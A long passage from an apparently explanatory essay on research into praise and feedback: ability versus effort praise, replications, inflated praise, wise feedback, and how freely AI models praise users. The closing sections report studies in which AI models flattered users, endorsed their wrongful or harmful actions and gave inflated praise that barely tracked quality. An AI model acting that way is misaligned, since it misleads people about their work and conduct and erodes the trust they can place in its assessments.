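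The three groups did about equally well on both the easier and the harder puzzles in the second study, and on the harder puzzles in the third. On the easier puzzles in the third study, according to the preprint, effort praise beat ability praise by 0.26 standard deviations (p = .044), and the message that combined fixed ability with hard work beat ability praise by 0.36. This suggests that encouraging effort can help a little even when the same sentence tells children their ability is fixed. But in the article, the difference between ability praise and effort praise is not significant for either kind of puzzle in either study, with p-values from .189 to .974. Because the result depends on the method of analysis, it is weak evidence.

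### Was it a fair test?

In *What Can Be Learned From Growth Mindset Controversies?*, Yeager and Dweck (2020) object that each of the Harbin studies was too small. When they pooled the data from all three, the difference between the two kinds of praise was significant at p < .05, and they conclude that Li and Bates "clearly replicated" the original finding.

Whether the studies were too small depends on the size of the effect. Li and Bates estimated that they had about an 85% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which looks optimistic. The second and third studies had only 70 to 74 children in each group, and a simple comparison of two groups that size would detect such an effect less than half the time. Controlling for the children's earlier scores would improve the odds somewhat. But Mueller and Dweck had reported an effect of 1.3 standard deviations, which a comparison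 of groups of 70 would almost never miss.

Yeager and Dweck may well be right that the type of praise made some difference in Harbin, but even if the pooled result is real, it is a poor replication because the effect is so small. For the easier puzzles, effort praise was ahead by 0.24, 0.06 and 0.26 standard deviations in the preprint's estimates. The average is 0.19, or about 3 IQ points, roughly a seventh of the 20 points that made the original study famous. For the harder puzzles, both estimates were 0.06.

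Progress Focused's *Growth mindset debunked?* (2020) summarises a commentary in which Dweck and Yeager also argued that the Harbin children never really failed. These children scored nearly 2.5 standard deviations higher than the American ones, and a child who has just solved most of the puzzles may not believe an experimenter who says she did badly. This is the best objection, because the theory is about failure. It would explain why the groups did equally well afterwards, and perhaps why they gave the same reasons for their results.

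The ease of the hard set can't explain the results for choice of task, though, because the children chose between safe problems and instructive ones right after the praise, before they had seen the hard set. In the original study, the two groups differed by 59 percentage points on this choice. In the first Harbin study, Li and Bates found no sign of a difference (p = .626). A small sample can't account for that either, since each group had more than twice as many children as in the original.

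Culture might affect how children respond to praise. In the international PISA tests of 15-year-olds, students who believe that intelligence can grow tend to score higher in almost every country, but, as Yeager and Dweck point out, not in China. *Relationships between growth mindsets and math achievement across socioeconomic status*, a later analysis of PISA data, also cites studies of Chinese students in which such beliefs had little or no connection with results. These correlations between beliefs and scores don't show that Chinese children react differently to praise, and an experiment in Beijing, described below, suggests that some of them react much as the American children did. Mueller and Dweck also reported that the effect was the same across ethnic groups, though all their participants lived in the United States.

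Age and wording are less likely explanations. The children in both sets of studies averaged about 10 to 11 years old, and five bilingual speakers checked the translations of the materials. The active control changed the design, but Li and Bates kept the original two sentences in all three studies, so the main drawback was fewer children per group. The Harbin studies also have some weaknesses that the critics emphasized less. Li and Bates assigned children to groups in a fixed rotation instead of at random, and the experimenter who gave the praise in the first study also scored the puzzles, so she knew which children were supposed to do better.

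### Is effort praise better than no praise?

Every child in the original experiments heard that they had a really high score, so the results show how ability praise compares with effort praise, but not whether either is better than saying nothing complimentary. *Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children's Failure Attribution* (Xing, Gao and colleagues, 2018) added a group that received no compliment. In that study, 103 fifth graders in Beijing worked through a similar sequence of puzzles. After the first set, some of the children heard that they must be very clever, some heard that they must have worked very hard, and the rest heard only how many problems they had got right.

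Xing and colleagues studied self-handicapping, which means creating or claiming an obstacle so that one can blame it for a failure. A student who doesn't revise, for example, can tell herself she would have passed if she had. They expected ability praise to encourage this, because a child with a reputation for cleverness has more to protect. They put no time limit on the last set of puzzles and counted spending less time on it as a sign of self-handicapping.

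| | Ability praise | Effort praise | Number correct only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before the failure (0 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Minutes spent on the last set | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Problems solved, first set | 7.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Problems solved, last set | 7.3 | 7.5 | 8.1 |

The children praised for ability spent less time on the last set and improved less than either of the other groups, and both differences were statistically significant. This looks like a replication in China of at least the harm from ability praise, but the ability-praise group happened to start with the highest scores, which left it less room to improve. It improved by 0.9 problems less than the effort-praise group but finished only 0.2 problems behind, so the real effect on performance is probably between those figures. It also isn't clear that these children were protecting their reputations. They may have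 been bored or discouraged, and any who reported anxiety may really have felt it.

More surprisingly, the children praised for effort did no better than those told only how many problems they had solved, and they reported more anxiety. Xing and colleagues suggest that by about age 11, children start to see effort and ability as substitutes, so "you must have worked very hard" can imply "because you aren't very clever". If that is right, effort praise may suit a seven-year-old better than a teenager or an adult.

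Younger children may also do well with praise that gives no explanation. In *High fives motivate*, Morris and Zentall (2014) told 95 kindergarteners, aged 5 and 6, stories in which the children themselves drew pictures for a teacher. The teacher responded to successful drawings with "You are a good drawer", "You did a good job drawing", "Yea", a thumbs up or a high five. The children then heard about two drawings that had gone wrong, such as a cat without ears, and said whether they would carry on and how good they felt they were at drawing.

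Persistence averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 among the children who had heard "You are a good drawer", and between 0.85 and 0.92 in all the other groups. Eye-tracking showed that the "good drawer" group also looked more often at the mistakes. "Yea" worked as well as "You did a good job drawing", and the children praised with gestures thought most highly of their own work. These results seem to be stronger evidence that labelling the child hurts than that praising effort helps. But the children didn't actually draw or fail at anything in this experiment, and a five-year-old's answer about an imaginary cat is very different from actual persistence.

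In *Effects of Praise and "Easy" Feedback on Children's Persistence and Self-Evaluations*, Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues used a real task and preregistered their study by recording their hypotheses before they had the results. Over Zoom, they gave 150 American children aged 7 and 8 online tangrams, puzzles in which shapes fit together to make a picture. After each of two successes, some children heard "You must be good at puzzles" and others heard "You must have worked hard on that puzzle". The experimenter then stopped them two minutes into a much harder puzzle and told them they hadn't finished it.

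The two kinds of praise made no significant difference to the children's persistence or to how they rated themselves. In an analysis they had not planned as a main test, Bennett-Pierre and colleagues found that children persisted more after effort praise than after no praise, by a fairly large 0.61 standard deviations. Xing and colleagues found no such advantage in performance, so that result needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

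The null result is also limited, because with 30 children in each group the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues chose that figure because similar experiments with younger children had found effects of 0.9 or more. Their result gives good reason to doubt that the effect is usually that large, but the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 or 0.3.

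### Growth-mindset programmes are a separate matter

Dweck is better known for the idea of a growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their intellectual ability. Schools in many countries have tried to teach it, and psychologists have argued for years about whether teaching it improves grades. That argument is separate from the one about praise, though people often confuse the two.

The largest American trial, *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement* (Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues, 2019), tested an online programme lasting less than an hour with a nationally representative sample of about 12,500 ninth graders. Students read that the brain gets stronger with exercise, like a muscle, and wrote a letter of advice to a future student who doubted their own ability. Among lower-achieving students, the programme raised grades by 0.11 standard deviations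 on average. It also led more students to take advanced mathematics.

Researchers who have pooled many such trials disagree about the result. *Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement across seventy-three PISA countries* summarises two meta-analyses. Burnette and colleagues found an average effect on achievement of 0.14 standard deviations, but expected the effect of any new programme to fall between −0.08 and 0.35. Macnamara and Burgoyne found an average of 0.05, which was no longer significant once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They attributed the apparent benefits to poor study design, flawed reporting and bias.

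Yeager and Dweck had already answered an earlier meta-analysis by Macnamara's group. They argued that an overall average is misleading because the programmes are meant for struggling students in schools where they can act on what they have learned, and that 0.1 standard deviations is a respectable effect for such short, cheap programmes. When another team later reanalysed Macnamara and Burgoyne's data and found positive effects, Macnamara and Burgoyne (2024) replied that the team had changed effect sizes and which studies were included, often without explaining why.

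Settling this dispute won't show whether one sentence of praise matters, because the programmes don't praise anybody. They teach students at some length that ability can grow and have them apply the idea to their own lives, and researchers judge the programmes by students' grades months later. Such a programme could work even if the wording of a compliment made no difference, and a compliment could change how a child tackles the next ten puzzles without affecting her grades.

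Yeager and Dweck themselves say that telling students they succeeded because they tried hard is not a growth-mindset intervention, so the Harbin praise experiments did not test one. That seems fair, and it counts against Edinburgh Neuroscience's announcement of the Harbin results, *Pupils do not benefit from so-called growth mindset, study shows* (2019), which treated them as evidence about a whole approach to teaching. But the distinction also means that the national trial is not evidence for effort praise. And Li and Bates had some reason to connect praise with mindset, since Mueller and Dweck had reported that a sentence of ability praise made children more likely to see intelligence as fixed.

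### What is left of the original claims?

The claim about performance has weakened the most. Effort praise may give children a small advantage over ability praise after a failure, perhaps 0.2 standard deviations on easier puzzles, but the true figure could be zero. Effort praise would presumably work by making children try harder, and it isn't clear how much that helps on a short reasoning test. Bates (2025) offered people two pounds for improving on an IQ test, found no significant benefit in two experiments, and concluded that effort has no effect on scores. The commentary *Effort Matters* replies that a non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is zero, which also applies to the Harbin results.

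None of these experiments tested whether effort praise helps children learn more over a term. The children solved reasoning puzzles they hadn't been taught to solve, and the final test came minutes after the praise. So even taken at face value, the original results show only that praise can affect how well children use the ability they already have.

The evidence that ability praise reduces persistence is somewhat better. It comes from American fifth graders, kindergarteners and the children in Beijing who spent less time on their last puzzles. But most researchers measured persistence by asking children what they would like to do. Even Mueller and Dweck found no significant difference in one of their four studies, and neither Li and Bates nor Bennett-Pierre and colleagues found a reliable one.

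If praise affects which tasks children choose, that effect would matter most for learning, because a child who avoids difficult problems misses the practice. In one of the original studies, 67% of children chose safe problems after ability praise, compared with 8% after effort praise. The figures were 69% and 12% in another study and 55% and 23% in a third, while in a fourth the difference was not significant. Li and Bates found no effect on task choice in Harbin, and the usual defences of the original finding don't explain why. This part of the experiment would be easy to repeat with several hundred children, since it takes only a few minutes and no child has to fail.

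### Do the findings apply to adults using an AI?

All of this research involved children, and nearly all of them heard the praise from an adult they had just met. The evidence on adults is thin. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues describe an experiment in which college students reported more interest in a task after process praise than after person praise, but were no more likely to take extra puzzles home. They also cite work suggesting that adolescents can take process praise as a sign that the speaker doubts their ability. Xing and colleagues suspected the same of their 11-year-olds. Adults would probably be at least as quick to draw that conclusion.

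An AI assistant is also poorly placed to praise effort, because it usually sees only what the user types. A teacher can watch a child struggle with a puzzle, but an assistant can't tell whether a paragraph took ten minutes or three hours. "You clearly worked hard on this" is therefore often a guess, and the user knows it. Praise for the user's method is easier to justify, because the method is often visible in the work.

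If Mueller and Dweck's account holds for adults, much of the harm from ability praise should be hard to see while people are using an assistant. In most of their studies, children who had just been told they were smart were already more likely to choose safe problems. But they enjoyed the puzzles and expected to do well as much as the other children did, and their enjoyment and scores fell behind only after a failure. An assistant that steps in whenever its users get stuck may delay that failure until they have to work alone. A researcher comparing the effects of "You're a natural at this" and "That substitution was a good choice" would therefore need to give people a hard task to do without help afterwards, and then see whether they went on to another.

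Until someone does that, an assistant would lose little by not commenting on its users' intelligence. The Beijing children who heard only how many problems they had solved were the least anxious of the three groups and finished with the highest scores.

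## Does it matter whether praise is deserved and informative?

The Beijing children who were told only how many problems they had solved received information about their work but no compliment. Psychologists call such information feedback. People often mix it with praise or blame, as when a teacher writes "Good, but you forgot the minus sign", so research on feedback can give some idea of which part helps people improve.

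In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled 131 studies that compared people who received feedback on a task with people who didn't. Feedback improved performance by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but it made performance worse in roughly a third of the comparisons.

Kluger and DeNisi explain this by arguing that feedback can direct people's attention to the details of the task, to their motivation to do it, or to themselves, and that it helps less as their attention moves from the task towards the self. A student who is told "You dropped a minus sign in line three" knows where to look. If she is told "You're a natural at this", she may wonder whether she really is instead of looking for the mistake. An insult could distract her in the same way.

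*The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) lists Kluger and DeNisi's average effects for different kinds of feedback and task. The table gives some of them in standard deviations.

| | Average effect if true | Average effect if not |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback included praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| The feedback aimed to discourage | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| The feedback strongly threatened self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
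| The feedback described changes since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| The task was very complex | 0.03 | 0.55 |

The 0.34 in the first row is for feedback without praise, rather than for no feedback. On these figures, feedback with praise helped a little, but less than feedback without it. Discouraging people was worse than praising them. Telling people how their work had changed since earlier attempts worked well, which can be very encouraging for someone who has improved.

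These averages come from comparing different studies, so praise may not explain the first gap. Researchers interested in praise may have chosen tasks on which no feedback helps much, and the last row shows how much the task can matter. Feedback from computers also did better than other feedback (0.41 against 0.23). That would fit the theory if people feel less judged by a program than by a person, but the programs of that period didn't write fluent compliments.

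### Feedback about the work and feedback about the person

Hattie and Timperley divide feedback into four levels. Feedback about the task covers what is right, wrong or missing, such as "You need to include more about the Treaty of Versailles". Feedback about the process covers the method, and feedback about self-regulation helps students check and direct their own work. Feedback about the self, such as "You are a great student", judges the person. Hattie and Timperley also put "Great effort" on its own at this level, because it contains almost no information about the task.

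In "The Power of Feedback", Hattie and Timperley argue that good feedback tells students what they are aiming for, how they are doing and what to do next. Praise for the person usually does none of this, so they consider it the least effective level of feedback. They think praise works better when it describes what the student did, but they expect even that to have a limited effect.

Praise may also make useful information that comes with it less effective. In an experiment by Ruth Butler that Hattie and Timperley describe, written comments alone improved learning, but marks, comments with marks, and praise did not. Hattie and Timperley conclude that teachers weaken their corrective feedback when they mix it with personal remarks, as in "Good boy, that is correct".

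Hattie and Timperley estimated the average effect of feedback at 0.79 by averaging meta-analyses, some of which included the same studies. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) used the individual studies behind earlier reviews, covering 435 studies and more than 61,000 people. The average effect was 0.48 after the researchers removed some extreme results, and about 17% of the effects were negative. The average was 0.24 for simple rewards and punishments, 0.46 for corrections, and 0.99 for feedback that also helped students understand and manage their own learning.

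The 0.99 is probably too high an estimate of what a more informative comment would achieve. It comes from only 42 effects, and feedback this detailed is hard to separate from extra teaching. Studies that only compared students before and after feedback also found larger effects (0.63) than those with a control group (0.42). The 0.24 combines pleasant and unpleasant consequences of many kinds, so it doesn't measure the effect of praise alone. Still, the ranking agrees with Kluger and DeNisi's theory, and corrections alone, based on 238 effects, had nearly twice the effect of rewards and punishments.

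On average, feedback had a smaller effect on motivation (0.33), which included self-efficacy and persistence, than on learning (0.51). About a fifth of the effects on motivation were negative, and 86% of the feedback behind those effects consisted of rewards or punishments with little information. So feedback with little information about people's work isn't reliably good for their motivation either.

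People like praise all the same. In one survey of adolescents, only 10% wanted teachers to say nothing when they did well, although most preferred to hear the praise in private. An AI company that asked its users whether they wanted compliments would probably get a similar answer, but it wouldn't learn whether the compliments helped. AI feedback can still be informative. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) found that most of GPT-4's comments on a mock statistics exam explained why an answer was right or wrong, though fewer suggested how to study.

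### Praise that doesn't depend on the work

Even a compliment with no detail can be informative if the speaker gives it more often to good work than to weak work. Suppose half of a student's drafts are good, and an assistant calls 90% of the good ones and 30% of the weak ones "excellent". Out of every 100 drafts, 45 good ones and 15 weak ones get the compliment, so a draft that gets it has a 75% chance of being good. If the assistant also praises 90% of the weak drafts, the chance falls to 50%, the same as before the student asked.

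A writer who doesn't know how freely an AI assistant gives praise may take its compliments as evidence that her work is good and become overconfident. If she does know, she will learn to ignore them, even when she has written something excellent.

Undeserved success can also make people anxious to protect a reputation they don't know how to keep. Edward Jones and Steven Berglas, whom Hattie and Timperley quote, thought people learn to self-handicap after rewards that leave them "deeply uncertain about what the reward was for".

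According to research by Kulhavy and Stock, corrections help most when learners were sure of a wrong answer, because they then study the correction for longer. An assistant that praises a confidently mistaken student instead of correcting her therefore also deprives her of feedback when it would help most.

### One extra word

Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014), in *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, tested whether stronger praise discourages children with low self-esteem. They first gave 712 adults, mostly parents, short descriptions of children who had made a drawing, solved a maths problem or played the piano, and asked what they would say to them. About 33% of the praise for children with low self-esteem was inflated, compared with 18% for children with high self-esteem. Parents who gave their own children maths exercises at home showed the same tendency.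 Adults seem to use inflated praise as a remedy for low self-esteem, so it may go most often to the children it suits least.

The main experiment took place at a science museum in Amsterdam. After filling in a self-esteem questionnaire, 240 children aged 8 to 12 copied van Gogh's *Wild Roses* for a fictional professional painter. Each child then received a handwritten note, supposedly from him. Some children read "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", others read the same sentence without "incredibly", and the rest received a note that didn't mention the quality of their drawing.

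The children then chose what to draw next from four pairs of pictures, each with an easy and a difficult version. The researchers told them they might make many mistakes on the difficult pictures but would learn a lot, and that they would learn little from the easy ones.

Neither kind of praise changed the average number of difficult pictures the children chose. But children with lower self-esteem chose fewer difficult pictures than children with higher self-esteem after inflated praise, and more after plain praise. For each standard deviation lower a child's self-esteem was, the effect of adding "incredibly" shifted towards the easy pictures by about half a picture out of four.

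Brummelman and colleagues suggest that the stronger compliment sets a higher standard for the next drawing. A confident child may see a chance to impress the painter again, while an unconfident one may prefer a task on which she can't disappoint him. This resembles Bandura and Locke's point that encouragement can help by raising people's goals, except that here the higher goal scares some children away. The researchers didn't measure what the children feared, so this explanation is a guess. They tested two others and found no support for either. Children with low self-esteem found the inflated note as sincere as the plain one, and they didn't take it as a sign that the painter thought they lacked talent.

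Inflated praise seems to harm a minority of children. Compared with plain praise, it significantly reduced the choice of difficult pictures only among children more than 1.3 standard deviations below average in self-esteem. If the scores followed a normal curve, that would be about one child in ten, or roughly eight in each of the three groups. Inflated praise increased the choice of difficult pictures among children more than half a standard deviation above average, who would be about three in ten. These results are fairly weak and come from one experiment. The children only chose pictures, so nobody knows whether those who picked the easy ones went on to learn less.

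The experiment also didn't test whether the praise was deserved, since Brummelman and colleagues classified praise as inflated by its wording. But the researchers assigned the notes at random, so the drawings in each group should have been about equally good, and "incredibly" must have overstated their quality more often than "beautiful" did.

### How praise can signal low expectations

People judge work partly by what they expected of the person who did it. Vennemeyer and colleagues proposed a model of warranted praise in which the same answer deserves more praise when it comes from a beginner than when it comes from an expert. A listener can also infer from praise what the speaker expected. If a tutor seems amazed that a student solved a routine equation, the student may conclude that the tutor hadn't thought she could.

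Schoneveld and Brummelman (2023), in *You did incredibly well!*, asked 63 Dutch children aged 10 to 13 about imaginary pairs of pupils who had each answered seven out of ten questions correctly. When the teacher told one pupil "You did well!" and the other "You did INCREDIBLY well!", 79% of the children thought the second pupil was less smart, and 83% thought that pupil had worked harder. When the teacher told one pupil "You did well!" and gave the other no praise, 76% thought the praised pupil was less smart. One child explained that the praised pupil "has more difficulties with the topic".

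The children seem to have seen effort and ability as substitutes, as Xing and colleagues suspected of the 11-year-olds in Beijing. Earlier studies by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and colleagues found that students also draw conclusions from criticism. Older students thought a teacher had a high opinion of their ability if the teacher criticised a failure and reacted neutrally to a success, and a low opinion if the teacher praised a success and reacted neutrally to a failure. Younger children took praise and criticism at face value.

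In a separate experiment, Schoneveld and Brummelman found some evidence that such suspicions can be right. They asked 106 primary school teachers what they would say to imaginary pupils with equally high grades. When a pupil came from a poor family, 23% of the teachers' praise was inflated, compared with 14% when the family was rich. The teachers also credited the poorer pupil's success to hard work more often.

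Children in the drawings experiment didn't think the inflated note implied low ability, which seems to contradict this. But they were judging their own praise and couldn't see anyone else's note. In the classroom stories, the children compared two pupils and knew both had the same score. The stories also contained little except the score and the praise, so Schoneveld and Brummelman expect the effects to be weaker in real life.

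People usually talk to an AI assistant in private, so they don't see how it replies to others. A user could still notice that her assistant lavishly praises simple questions but answers difficult ones without praise. A student who compares replies with a friend might also find that the friend's similar essay got three corrections while hers got three compliments, and she would have some reason to prefer the corrections.

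### Telling struggling students to feel good about themselves

Some encouragement tells people to value themselves whatever their results, without evaluating their work. Self-esteem and school performance are only modestly correlated, and part of that correlation exists because doing well at school raises self-esteem. But it seems reasonable to hope that a student who has failed an exam will try again sooner if she doesn't feel worthless.

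In *Attempting to Improve the Academic Performance of Struggling College Students*, Forsyth, Lawrence and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned low-performing students in a psychology class to receive different messages. Some messages encouraged students to maintain their sense of self-worth, while others urged them to take responsibility for their results and control over them. Students with Ds and Fs did worse after the self-worth messages, while students in the other groups did not change. The researchers had predicted that both kinds of message would help.

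This study covered a single class, so the damage could easily be larger or smaller elsewhere. But the result is hard to dismiss, because the students were randomly assigned and it went against the researchers' own prediction. The study is also unusually relevant because it measured course performance, whereas the praise experiments mostly measured a few minutes of puzzles or choices between tasks.

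A likely reason is that the messages made a bad grade feel less urgent. In terms of control theory, a student whose main goal is to feel all right about herself can close the gap between that goal and how she feels by reading a kind message, without studying. Nobody measured this, however, and the messages may instead have annoyed students who wanted practical help. The responsibility messages directed students' attention to the work but didn't improve grades either, so directing attention there isn't enough if students don't know what to do.

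### High standards and an assurance

A teacher could soften criticism of weak work with praise, but the student may suspect that the praise is just meant to be kind. Psychologists have studied an alternative called wise feedback, in which the teacher says that the criticism reflects high standards and assures the student that they can meet them.

In *The mentor's dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) gave Black and White undergraduates detailed, largely negative comments from a White reviewer on essays they had written. Some students received only the criticism. For others, the reviewer added either general praise or a statement that the comments reflected high standards the student could meet. After criticism alone, Black students rated the reviewer as more biased than White students did and were less motivated to continue with the task. Adding the statement about high standards and the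 student's ability to meet them largely removed these differences, and it worked better than adding praise.

Black students had good reason to wonder whether a White reviewer's harsh comments reflected prejudice. Kind comments might reflect it too. Schoneveld and Brummelman cite several American studies in which White evaluators praised Black students more, and criticised them less, than White students. High standards give the student another explanation for the criticism, and a reviewer would have little reason to apply them to a student they thought incapable.

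Yeager and colleagues tested the idea in schools in the experiment described earlier. In their first study, the note about high expectations made students more likely to submit a revised essay than the bland note did. In their second, it improved the final drafts. Because the students had their teacher's comments, even the better drafts show assisted performance. The first draft of their next essay would have been a better test of competence.

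In a 2017 follow-up, Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues reported much longer-lasting effects. According to the UT Austin College of Liberal Arts, Black students who received the high-expectations note had fewer disciplinary incidents the following year, and more of them were enrolled in college over five years later. The researchers suggest that restoring a student's trust at the right age can start a virtuous cycle in which teachers and students respond better to each other.

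One note could affect students' decisions about college, but that is a lot to expect of it. The research society SRCD describes the experiment as a pilot with 88 students, both Black and White. If half of them received each note, five students in one group deciding differently about college would change that group's rate by 11 percentage points. The change would be about twice as large if the analysis counted only Black students and they made up half of the group. I would need a much larger trial before treating the effect on college as established.

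*Wise feedback and trust in higher education* reports an experiment that did not reproduce the earlier benefits. It gave 94 undergraduates either a wise feedback message or a control message. Students in both groups already trusted their instructors and the university, and continued to do so all semester, so if wise feedback works by restoring trust, it had little room to help them. The experiment may also have missed a modest benefit, because with about 47 students in each group it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

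### Three replies to the same paragraph

Suppose a student asks for comments on this paragraph:

> Schools should start later because teenagers need more sleep. One school moved its start from 8:00 to 9:00 and its grades went up the next year. This proves that starting later makes students learn more, so every school should do it.

An inflated reply might be: "What an incredibly powerful paragraph! You have a real gift for argument, and that example is perfect." This misleads her about the work, because the example is the weakest part of the paragraph. It also gives her nothing to do next, and if she believes it, she will probably rely on a single example again in her next essay.

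Bare criticism might be: "One school can't prove this. Something else may have changed that year, such as the teachers or the marking. You also ignore objections, such as the parents who have to be at work by 8:30." Now she knows what is wrong and can work out that she should look for evidence from other schools and answer the parents' objection. But she doesn't know whether these are ordinary faults in a decent draft or signs that she can't write. If she already fears that she can't, she may give up.

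A reply that sets a high standard and assures her she can meet it could keep every word of that criticism and add, "I'm judging this by whether it would persuade a sceptical head teacher, and I think you can write a paragraph that does." She learns of no further faults, but she knows what the revision has to achieve and has a reason to attempt it. The assurance doesn't hide how much work remains, so it is less likely than the inflated reply to make her stop early.

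If she doesn't know how to find evidence from other schools, she also needs to hear where to look. Otherwise the assurance may backfire, as Bandura warned.

An AI assistant that has seen only this paragraph doesn't know whether she can persuade a head teacher. But the paragraph shows that she has already found one school that changed its hours, so the assistant could tell her that she can probably find another.

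## How freely do AI assistants praise, and does the praise track quality?

Some researchers have measured how often AI models praise people's work and whether they praise good work more than weak work. Others have counted how often models side with users in disputes or accept users' mistakes. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a result from 2024 may not apply to the assistant someone uses today.

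### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is the best-known measurement, but it concerns people's conduct, not the quality of their work.

On 3,027 requests for advice, humans endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The models also answered 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They sided with 51% of the posters, although the forum had judged every one of them to be in the wrong. Given 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

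The 49% is probably a gap in percentage points, because a percentage increase over the Reddit forum's rate of zero is undefined, and 49 lies between the gaps of 48 and 51 for the first two sets. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the requests for advice.

The rates for advice and harmful acts also exclude replies that took no clear side, which were the majority. For a typical model, the rates counted only about 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice and about 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts. The 47% is therefore about 10% of all replies about harmful acts. The forum's rate was zero only because Cheng and colleagues chose posts where the forum had ruled against the poster. The 51% shows that models often contradict such verdicts, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary friend would.

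Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of this affirmation in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model set up to respond in one of these two ways.

People who received the endorsement rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 points on a seven-point scale in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points. Neither giving the reply a friendlier tone nor telling people that a human had written it significantly changed these judgements.

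These experiments measured whether people think they are in the right, which is not a skill, so they don't show that praise inflates people's opinion of their abilities. They also had no neutral group, because people often took "neutral" replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people less sure of themselves.

The participants also rated the replies that endorsed them 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied diaries, interviews and chats from 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support. They similarly concluded that the AI's uniformly positive language seemed to help build trust.

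### Praise for people's work

Herklotz and colleagues also recorded how often GPT-4 praised students in the mock statistics exam described earlier, which 70 students in Munich took in January 2024. They examined 276 of the model's comments in detail. About 68% contained praise such as "Well done!", though praise made up only 3% of the text. Students with full marks received praise far more often than students with zero marks, so the praise gave students some information about their answers.

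On one exam platform, GPT-4 sometimes praised answers that were not fully correct. When a student named two of the three measures of central tendency, it wrote "Good work" and then reminded the student to answer every part of the question. That praise is fairly harmless, since most of the answer was right. It may also partly reflect the platform's instruction to "consistently use positive, motivating language".

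*Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education* (Agostini and Picasso, 2026) found even more frequent praise. Seven models, in versions from September 2024, assessed 35 lesson plans written by groups of trainee teachers. The instructions asked each model to act as an impartial lecturer and didn't ask for encouragement, but all seven praised every plan. No model corrected specific errors in more than five plans, and two, including GPT-4o, corrected none.

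Every plan received praise, so the groups could have learned something from the praise only by how strong it was, which the study did not measure. Most of the models also criticised the structure or approach of at least 28 plans, so the praise was not empty flattery. The counts are not very reliable, because a version of GPT-4o made them.

In June 2026, Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether praise tracks quality by deliberately varying the quality of what four models were given, using the measure of excess praise described earlier. The material included right and wrong answers to maths, chemistry and economics questions, moral arguments of varying quality, and profound-sounding nonsense. The supposed users ranged from children to professors. Half of the messages contained only the user's contribution, and the other half added "What do you think?"

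| Share of replies with excessive praise | Contribution only | With "What do you think?" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% |

For three of the models, the overall rate is the average of the other two rates. For GPT-5.4 that average would be about 11%, so one of its figures may be wrong. Still, asking for an opinion made excessive praise more common in every model, so people who ask because they want an honest assessment may be less likely to get one.

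The rate of excessive praise depended much more on the subject than on whether the model was Claude or GPT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 0.3% of its replies about chemistry and 1.3% of those about economics, but in 41.9% of those about moral arguments. On moral arguments, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. When a supposed teacher offered the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude praised its "poetic, contemplative quality". So praise for a chemistry answer, which a student can look up, may be fairly trustworthy. Praise for an essay or an idea deserves more suspicion, and the student may have no easy way to check whether her argument is any good.

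Praise rose with merit, but not by much. GPT-5.4's average praise score was 0.43 in the tenth of cases that warranted the least praise and 1.87 in the tenth that warranted the most. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrast this fourfold rise with a nearly 200-fold rise in the praise warranted, from 0.04 to 8.12. The 8.12 is hard to interpret because the measure doesn't count too little praise as an error, so it can't show whether the best contributions deserved a score of 3 or 8. The low end is more informative, since GPT-5.4 gave those contributions about ten times as much praise as they warranted.

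Most of the praise, excessive or not, was for the user's answer or argument. The models often called ordinary ideas insightful or nuanced, but praised users' ability less often. This makes Mueller and Dweck's experiments on ability praise less relevant to AI assistants than the research on inflated praise.

People also disagree about when praise is excessive. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two American educators, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, to judge some of the replies. The educators' agreement score was 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the researchers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers judged replies themselves, they found excessive praise in 18.6% of Claude's replies and 17.0% of GPT-5.4's, which reverses the order in the table, so the difference between those two models is too uncertain to matter.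 All four models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and their successors may praise more or less freely.

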